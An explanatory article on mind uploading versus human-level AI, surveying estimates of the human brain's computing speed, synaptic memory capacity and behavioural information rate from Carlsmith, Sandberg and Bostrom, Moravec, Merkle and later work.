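# Mind uploading, human-level AI and the computing power of the human brain

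## What does it mean to copy a brain or to learn from it, and why does its capacity matter?

Whole brain emulation, better known as mind uploading, is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and turn the scan into software that would behave much as the original brain did. Nobody has copied a human brain this way, or fully copied the brain of any animal. In another line of research, scientists work out how brains learn or perceive, and programmers build artificial intelligence (AI) on the same principles without copying a particular brain.

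Copying a brain or learning from it could in principle produce a machine that thinks as well as a person, and how much a human brain computes and stores matters for both. If one ordinary server could match a brain, hardware would be no obstacle, and the remaining work would be in scanning or software. If the brain were more powerful than every computer on Earth, neither effort could succeed soon unless someone found a method much more efficient than the brain's own.

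### Two routes and a third possibility

The fruit fly is the clearest example so far of copying a brain. Scientists spent about five years turning electron-microscope images of a fly's brain into a connectome, a complete map of its neurons (nerve cells) and of the synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues ran that map as a program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Shiu co-wrote, describes the method. Each of more than 127,000 digital neurons added up its incoming signals, let some of the total leak away, and fired on reaching a threshold. The connections came from the map, and the team tuned only one number, a single scale for all synapses. They set it so that activating the neurons that taste sugar would drive the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model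 then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. It did not fly, court or learn, and most of its neurons stayed silent during the run. Copying a human brain this way would take the same steps with about 600,000 times as many neurons.

A program that beat the best human players at Go is a good example of learning from the brain without copying any player's brain. It combined reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, with deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Reinforcement learning grew out of research on conditioning in animals. The review *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) presents the combination as two brain-inspired ideas compounding.

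It is hard to say how much credit the brain deserves for such successes. Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint* that deep learning took key principles from neuroscience. But it corrects its errors by a procedure that real neurons almost certainly do not follow. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories complains in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that researchers could long justify almost any "toy ideas" about thinking by pointing to the brain, because too little was known about it to contradict them. He expects connectomes and brain-scale computers to end that. He also says that truly brain-inspired algorithms will arrive soon, but that is so far only a prediction.

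Some AI borrows little from the brain. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can finish a sentence as a person would, but their artificial neurons, the connections between them and much else in their architecture differ from the brain's. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and calls the wish to replicate the brain an "anthropocentric trap". Electronic signals travel near the speed of light, while nerve signals reach about 120 metres per second at best, and one machine can pass a learned skill to another by copying a file. The same paper compares a network that learned to classify photographs in 74.7 seconds with a human, who needs months or years. The comparison favours the machine, since a child learns much more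 in that time than how to label pictures. The line between this kind of AI and the brain-inspired kind is blurred, because today's networks descend from a simplified mathematical model of the neuron that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943.

### Emulation and simulation

A language model can still look like a copy of someone. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine one trained on a person's diary that convincingly reproduces the person's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. This is because a diary holds far less information than it would take to specify the brain that wrote it, so many different inner states are consistent with the same diary.

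The diary model is a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what causes them. An emulation also reproduces the inner workings, at some chosen level of detail, so it behaves correctly for the same reasons as the original. The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). *Whole Brain Emulation*, their roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, also defines it formally. Suppose a system has a state x that changes under a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs, and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. An emulation, unlike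 a simulation, therefore can't rely on a clever G to get the right outputs from quite different inner workings.

The strict form of this definition doesn't work for brains. Three neurons are enough to produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer match, so even a very accurate copy would come to behave differently from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

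Uploading a person requires an emulation of their brain, but human-level AI only has to produce the right outputs, however it arrives at them. Human-level AI here means a system that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people do.

### How much understanding each route needs

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could copy a brain without first understanding it. They hypothesize that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and connections and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but very little knowledge of why the whole works. Suppose the brain ties the features of an object together through rhythms in which many neurons fire in step. A correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms whether or not its programmers knew that they mattered.

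Reverse engineering the brain means working out how its parts produce its abilities, well enough to rebuild the function in another form. Most of the biological detail can then be left out. For example, a programmer who knows what the retina computes can write code that does the same job without simulating its cells. Understanding and computing power can partly substitute for each other, because a less detailed model needs less computing power but requires its builders to understand more.

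The worm *C. elegans* is a discouraging test of these ideas. It has only 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram has been available since 1986, but Carlsmith (2020) noted in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Schons blames missing data, since the best recordings capture the activity of only about half of the worm's neurons. That is a fair defence, but a simulation also needs the "local rules". A wiring diagram does not contain them, and inferring them from structure remains an unsolved problem.

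Jonas and Kording (2017) tested reverse engineering by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor. Although they could observe and manipulate every part of the chip, the methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how it processes information. This result favors the claim that a brain can be copied without being understood, and it weakens the hope that a brain scan will explain intelligence.

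Sandberg and Bostrom qualify their claim by noting that researchers need some theory to tell which data are relevant and some understanding of higher functions to check whether a model is working.

### What would count as success

Because "copying a brain" can mean several things, Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possible achievements as a ladder.

| Rung | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
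| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between every object in the scan and an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
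| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role | The ability to fill a given role, such as doing every task of a job |
| 6b | Mind | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity | Being the same person as the original, or that person's surviving continuation |

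The fly model falls short even of rung 3, since it reproduces a few circuits in an otherwise quiet brain. Rung 4 would be human-level AI, but it would not reproduce any particular person. Most people mean rung 5 when they speak of mind uploading. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their makers will have to pool data from many brains.

Sandberg and Bostrom set the sixth rung aside, and Carlsmith likewise leaves consciousness and personal identity out of his estimates. We cannot tell from computing speed whether a running model feels anything, or whether it is the person whose brain was scanned.

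### The brain in numbers, and the units of computing

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with some 69 billion in the cerebellum, which makes up only a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The total is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains and calculated that a sample that small is consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women found an average of 67 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the later study, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). This disagreement hardly matters for estimates of the brain's computing power, because the number of synapses is far less certain.

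Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When incoming signals push the voltage across a neuron's membrane past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a spike runs down the cell's output fibre. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. Weights change with experience, and synapses form and disappear. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

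Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and gives 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%. A common-sense working figure of 100 to 170 trillion for the whole brain is at the low end of that range.

The average neuron fires roughly once per second. Electrodes in the human cortex and hippocampus typically record resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, but they may pick up active cells more often than quiet ones. Carlsmith prefers a range of 0.1 to 1, citing Lennie's (2003) argument that if neurons averaged even 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, which is about 20 watts.

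Computer engineers measure arithmetic in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures the amount of computing, and FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP would be enough to do what neurons do, without assuming that neurons do arithmetic themselves.

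Simulating a brain usually takes more than fast arithmetic. A computer also needs memory to hold the model, and bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processors or from one chip to another. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, and the model ran 120 times slower than real time, mainly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. In the human cortex, too, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, according to *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021).

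### Four quantities to keep apart

"The computing power of the brain" can mean at least four different quantities, though people often ask for it as if it were one number. Using a figure for one as a figure for another can be badly misleading.

The speed needed to match the brain's abilities is the FLOP/s at which some program, using any method, could do any cognitive task as well as a person. Studying the brain can show that a certain speed is enough, but it cannot easily show the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge with only one old bridge to look at. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether a better design would need only half as many.

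A program that copies the brain's mechanisms must work the way the brain does. The computing speed it needs depends on the level of detail, and is many orders of magnitude higher for a model of single molecules than for a model of whole cells. A human-level AI that works differently from the brain does not need to reach this speed.

Memory is the number of bytes needed to store the model, mainly the strengths and addresses of its synapses. A machine can be more than fast enough and still have too little memory, as Izhikevich found.

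The last quantity is the total computing needed to train a mind, which is an amount in FLOP, not a speed. Training can take far more computing than use. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. Anyone who builds human-level AI by machine learning has to do the computing to train the system. An emulation of an adult would largely avoid this if the scan can read the synapses, which store what the person has already learned. It would still take computing to process the scan and fit the model.

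## How much does a human brain compute, and how much does it store?

The brain's speed in FLOP/s can't be measured directly, so every estimate converts a measurable quantity, such as the number of synapses or the power consumption in watts, into arithmetic. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, sorted the conversions into four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model what neurons and synapses do. The functional method takes the arithmetic computers use to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method divides the brain's power consumption by the minimum energy needed for a step of computing. The communication method converts the communication between neurons into FLOP/s, using the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing supercomputers.

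### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. He reasons that a process inside a neuron affects thinking only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most of those signals pass through synapses, and the core of the estimate is a multiplication:

FLOP/s ≈ number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per arriving spike

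The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.

In the simplest model, an arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight. A program can represent this by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Some estimates allow two, because artificial neural networks multiply each weight by the strength of the incoming signal before adding it. But a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the multiplication would only ever be by 1 or 0 and can be skipped. An ordinary FLOP handles 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, since a synapse probably has no more than a few dozen distinguishable strengths.

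Real synapses are more complicated. A spike triggers the release of chemicals only some of the time, with a probability below 0.1 at some synapses and above 0.9 at others. Carlsmith expects that a program could imitate this with a random draw that takes little compute, and most models of neural networks leave it out. One neuroscientist he interviewed, Erik De Schutter, thought it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in some more complex way. The channels that let current into the receiving cell also take time to open and close, so each spike's effect rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that simulating this takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100. At 1 to 100 FLOP for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that arrive at synapses every second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

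Simulating when neurons fire could take as much computation as simulating synapses. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model neuron may need updating a thousand times a second whether or not it receives any input. A simple model, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the separate ion currents across the membrane, takes about 1.2 million. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning too, though he is less sure about that. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

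The estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update takes some number of FLOP. At one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates would have no new spike to process. Those updates can be skipped safely if the synapse does nothing between spikes. If its internal chemistry keeps changing in ways that matter, they must be counted, which would raise the estimate by a few orders of magnitude.

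Carlsmith lists arguments on both sides of his range, most fully in a shorter companion piece (Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*). One team needed a deep neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and giving every neuron in the brain such a network would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Other arguments point to a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and often act in groups, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to work within limits on space, energy and genome size, and could never redesign the brain from scratch. Counting the activity of each part may itself give too high an answer, since doing the same for a computer chip would give far more FLOP/s than the chip can deliver.

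Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but he admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Scaling up from the eye

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, avoided the question of what neurons do by asking what a piece of the brain achieves. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is comparatively clear and because robots need programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, set out the calculation in four steps:

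1. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. That makes a million detections of edges or motion per image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so an image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which comes to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
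4. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* recalls an earlier version in which Moravec scaled the same billion operations by the number of neurons. This gave 10¹³, a tenth as much, because neurons are packed much more tightly in the retina than in the rest of the brain. One could equally well scale by mass, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith found that the multiplier could range from a thousand to a million, which turns Moravec's billion into 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain.

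The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed 100 additions for each fibre's signal, repeated 100 times a second, which gave 10¹⁰ additions per second for the retina. He took the brain to be 100 to 10,000 times larger, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

Both men assumed that the retina does little more than detect edges and motion. Biologists have since found that it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected stimulus failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. Deep neural networks trained to predict the retina's output spikes do better on natural images than simpler models, but they would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling it up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶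 to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight because they depend on the size of the image and on details of the networks that nobody has shown to be necessary. They may therefore reflect the networks' inefficiency more than the amount of computation the retina does.

Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 classifies a picture into one of 1,000 categories with about 10⁹ FLOP. People can recognize about ten images a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if the network did everything the visual cortex does, 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the network made mistakes that no person would make. Accounting for these differences would raise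 the estimate by an unknown amount. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his own estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low.

Moravec conceded that his figure was too low to simulate real neurons, because it allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each one, and a neuron can emit up to 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons. His 10¹⁴ instructions per second is therefore an estimate for human-level AI, and is of little use for working out how much computing power uploading a person would take.

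In 2005, the inventor and technology forecaster Ray Kurzweil gave separate figures for matching the brain's function and for uploading a mind. For the first, he extrapolated from programs that imitate how people locate sounds, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which gave 10¹⁵. The simulation needed 10⁸ calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, and he multiplied this by 10¹¹ neurons.

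Kurzweil's upper bound for a simulation faithful enough to reproduce a person's personality was 10¹⁹ calculations per second. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil started with 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that each connection needs five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 events per second. That makes roughly 10¹⁶ events per second across the brain. He then multiplied by 1,000 calculations per event to capture how signals interact in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive them.

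The gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ makes uploading look 10,000 times harder than building human-level AI, but part of it comes from assuming that every connection always runs at its maximum rate. With an average of one spike per second instead of 200, Kurzweil's own method gives about 10¹⁷.

### What the energy supply allows

Merkle also used the brain's energy supply to estimate how far all its nerve impulses together could travel in a second. Many nerve fibres are wrapped in insulation with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. At each jump the fibre's membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. Merkle estimated the capacitance C of a gap and the insulated stretch beside it as 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the voltage V as 0.11 volts. The stored energy, ½CV², is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. He put the brain's total power at 25 watts and allowed 10 of those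 for signalling, enough for 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

Converting jumps into synaptic events took some guesswork. A person can recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds. Since a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, it can cross at most 100 in that time, while it travels perhaps 100 millimetres from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. That is one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to roughly one synaptic event. Merkle regarded 2 × 10¹⁵ as an upper bound because he chose small fibres that use little energy and left out the brain's other uses of energy. After comparing it with his other estimates, he concluded that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. His bound agrees well with Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events. But it limits only the number of events, and each could correspond to one FLOP or a hundred.

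The physicist Rolf Landauer established a more general limit in 1961, when he showed that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit forces a device that could have been in either of two states into a single state, which must release heat. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives the minimum as kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, that is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. In 2016 Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap, published a ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² bits per second, but he assumed 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives at body temperature.

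To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, we must also assume that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. That is plausible because a FLOP does much more than change one bit, but it isn't certain. A computation can in principle proceed without erasing anything, and then Landauer's minimum would not constrain it. Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, also pointed out that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case. Carlsmith doesn't regard the method as airtight, but some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in arguments of this kind.

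The brain almost certainly runs far below the thermodynamic ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing the ceiling by those factors gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second, about the same as the estimates based on synapse counts.

### Traffic between neurons

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, compared the brain with supercomputers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how well a machine moves data as it follows links through a large network. A spike crossing a synapse is a natural equivalent of following a link. AI Impacts put the brain at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The few computers it examined had about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform roughly 10¹⁶ to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

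Carlsmith had not vetted this method and discussed it only briefly. It is less independent of the others than it appears. The group calculated its range for TEPS by multiplying its estimate of the number of synapses, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, by its estimate of the firing rate, 0.1 to 2 per second. The mechanistic method uses nearly the same quantities. The result here is higher only because the supercomputers' ratio allows almost 600 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, where Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. That ratio probably doesn't apply to brains. Levy and Calvert found that the cortex uses far more energy for communication than for computation, which suggests that brains are built more for communication than supercomputers are. If so, the method overestimates how much arithmetic the brain does.

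### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are his personal estimates. He trained as a philosopher and says there is no consensus on the question in neuroscience or anywhere else.

The estimate also assumes that the computer runs the right software, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. A machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s running an ordinary program would be fast but have no human abilities. Software here includes trained AI models as well as handwritten programs, and Carlsmith warns that the right kind may be very hard to create. He also assumes that memory and bandwidth are plentiful.

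### Why published figures differ so much

Estimates of the brain's speed span a far wider range than Carlsmith's. A table in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. Most of them multiply neurons, synapses and firing rates, and they differ mainly in their inputs. The table below lists Carlsmith's count of spike arrivals, Merkle's synapse count and, as the roadmap reports them, older estimates by Freitas (1996), Dix (2005), Kurzweil (1999), Bostrom (1998) and Malickas.

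| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or cycles per second | Published result, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 | 10¹³–10¹⁵ |
| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ |
| Dix | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| Malickas | 10¹³–10¹⁵ | 100–1,000 | 10¹⁵–10¹⁸ |

The estimates in the table differ mostly because they assume different firing rates. Lennie's energy calculation implies that neurons averaging 13 spikes per second would use more power than the entire body, so the average cannot be 100 or more. If every estimate assumed one spike per second, they would all fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵.

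The highest figures come from counting computation inside the cell. Jack Tuszynski treated the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes that give a cell its shape, as bits that switch every nanosecond, which the roadmap converts into 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Paul Thagard suggested that individual protein molecules might count as processors, which the roadmap lists as 10²³. Carlsmith reads both proposals as 10²¹, seven orders of magnitude below the roadmap's figure for Tuszynski.

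Some of the spread comes from simple calculation errors. One line of the roadmap's table multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 compartments by 1,200 FLOP and gets 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1,200 FLOP to simulate one millisecond, so the total should be a thousand times higher. The same line gives the memory required as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, but 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments is only 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits.

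The estimates are also hard to compare because they use different units, variously bits, instructions, synaptic events and FLOP. Sandberg's blog post *Energetics of the brain and AI* calls such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" and points out that one processor operation may or may not correspond to a FLOP.

### Estimates since 2025

Recent work has mostly borrowed Carlsmith's number. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while noting that neurons do no arithmetic and that signal timing and the surrounding chemistry can affect what they do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It then allows two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. The increase is based on a guess about how inefficient future AI will be, not on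 new measurements of the brain.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and uses that figure as a unit for how much computing a civilization could support. It gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says that the question has "no canonical answer". It adds that including processes in dendrites, and then the slower chemical signals, would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith disagrees about the slower signals, which he expects to require little computation because they are slow.

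The highest of the recent figures comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which estimates 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The paper multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP and then by 1,000 to 2,000, the maximum number of spikes per second that a neuron's recovery time allows. The choice of firing rate has long been disputed. The high estimate holds if every neuron needs an update every millisecond, but if the arithmetic is necessary only when a neuron fires, an average rate of one spike per second would cut the result to about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

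### How much the synapses can hold

Neuroscientists generally think the brain keeps its long-term memories in the strengths of its synapses. Estimating the brain's storage therefore requires knowing how many bits each synapse holds, which depends on how many different strengths it can reliably have. A synapse with two possible strengths holds one bit, and one with 32 holds five.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined electron-microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They found places where a single nerve fibre made two or more synapses on the same dendrite. These synapses had the same history, because they had received the same spikes and belonged to the same receiving neuron. If plasticity were perfectly precise, they would be equally strong. Any difference in their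 strength is therefore a measure of the random error in plasticity.

The size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength, so the team could measure the error from the images. The smaller the error, the more distinct sizes fit between the smallest synapse and the largest. They found at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which corresponds to about 26 sizes. They used a lenient test, which counts two sizes as different if an ideal observer could tell which was larger 69% of the time.

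At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would store about 60 to 600 terabytes. Moravec had assumed one byte per synapse, which gives 100 terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses.

The figure is sometimes misquoted. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, reports it as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits. The 2023 paper *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per dendritic spine, the small bump on which most such synapses sit, across several species and brain areas. For rat hippocampus it gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and it attributes the difference from the higher figure to its method of calculation. At 1.9 to 3.4 bits each, the 164 trillion synapses of the human neocortex would store about 40 to 70 terabytes.

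Theoretical estimates are lower still. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, models of networks that recall stored patterns hold slightly under one bit per synapse, and a model of the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum held only 0.25 bits. The two kinds of estimate measure different things. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (2014) distinguishes what an ideal observer could read by inspecting each synapse from what a network can store and reliably retrieve through the activity of its neurons. Retrieval recovers less because memories that share synapses interfere with one another. Someone copying a brain would inspect its synapses as the ideal observer does, and so would not be limited to what the brain's owner can retrieve.

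### The cost of recording the wiring

A list of synapse strengths is useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Giving each of the brain's 86 billion neurons its own number takes 37 bits per neuron, which rounds up to 5 bytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes a synapse by its sending and receiving neurons and the terminal on each side, and optionally by their positions and sizes. The two neuron numbers alone take 10 bytes, about 17 times as much as a strength of 4.7 bits. For the whole brain, the neuron numbers take 1,000 terabytes if there are 10¹⁴ synapses and 10,000 terabytes if there are 10¹⁵.

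Sorting the synapses by sending neuron could halve this, because each synapse would then need only the number of its receiving neuron. Compression could save more, because most neurons connect to others nearby, which can be identified with fewer digits. John Fiala's estimate in the roadmap is larger because it gives each synapse its own 48-bit identifier, in addition to the numbers of both neurons and a byte for its state. The total is 2 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 2,500 terabytes.

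The brain may also store memories in its wiring. When one synapse disappears and another grows elsewhere, the choice of the new partner stores information, just as a change of strength does. If a synapse could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons within reach, its location alone holds about 10 bits, twice what Bartol and colleagues found in its strength. It is unclear how much of this capacity the brain uses, since a location chosen at random would hold no memory.

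### How much people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of the energy limit) estimated human memory from test results rather than from synapses. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later they took tests, often true-or-false or multiple-choice, on which even a vague memory would help. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material separated what they remembered from what they could have guessed. He then divided the information remembered by the time spent memorizing it.

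*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) reports Landauer's estimate that people remember close to two bits per second, whatever the kind of material. Over a lifetime that adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Landauer also estimated how fast people forget and how much knowledge some everyday abilities require, and those methods gave about the same number.

Merkle noted that the estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also covers only what people can recognize or recall when asked, so it misses anything that shapes their behaviour but that they can't report. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the total would be only about a thousandth of the storage space in the synapses. Landauer speculated that people can recall things flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than their memories need.

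### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is slow in much the same way. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed nearly a century of measurements and found that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar results, so finger speed alone doesn't explain the limit. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorize its arrangement, which is one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹, or about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

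The rate is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognizing objects. The rate also counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. Pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing because it doesn't change the text.

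The eye takes in far more. Each of its six million colour-sensing cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister admit that they can't explain why people use only about one hundred-millionth of what their senses deliver.

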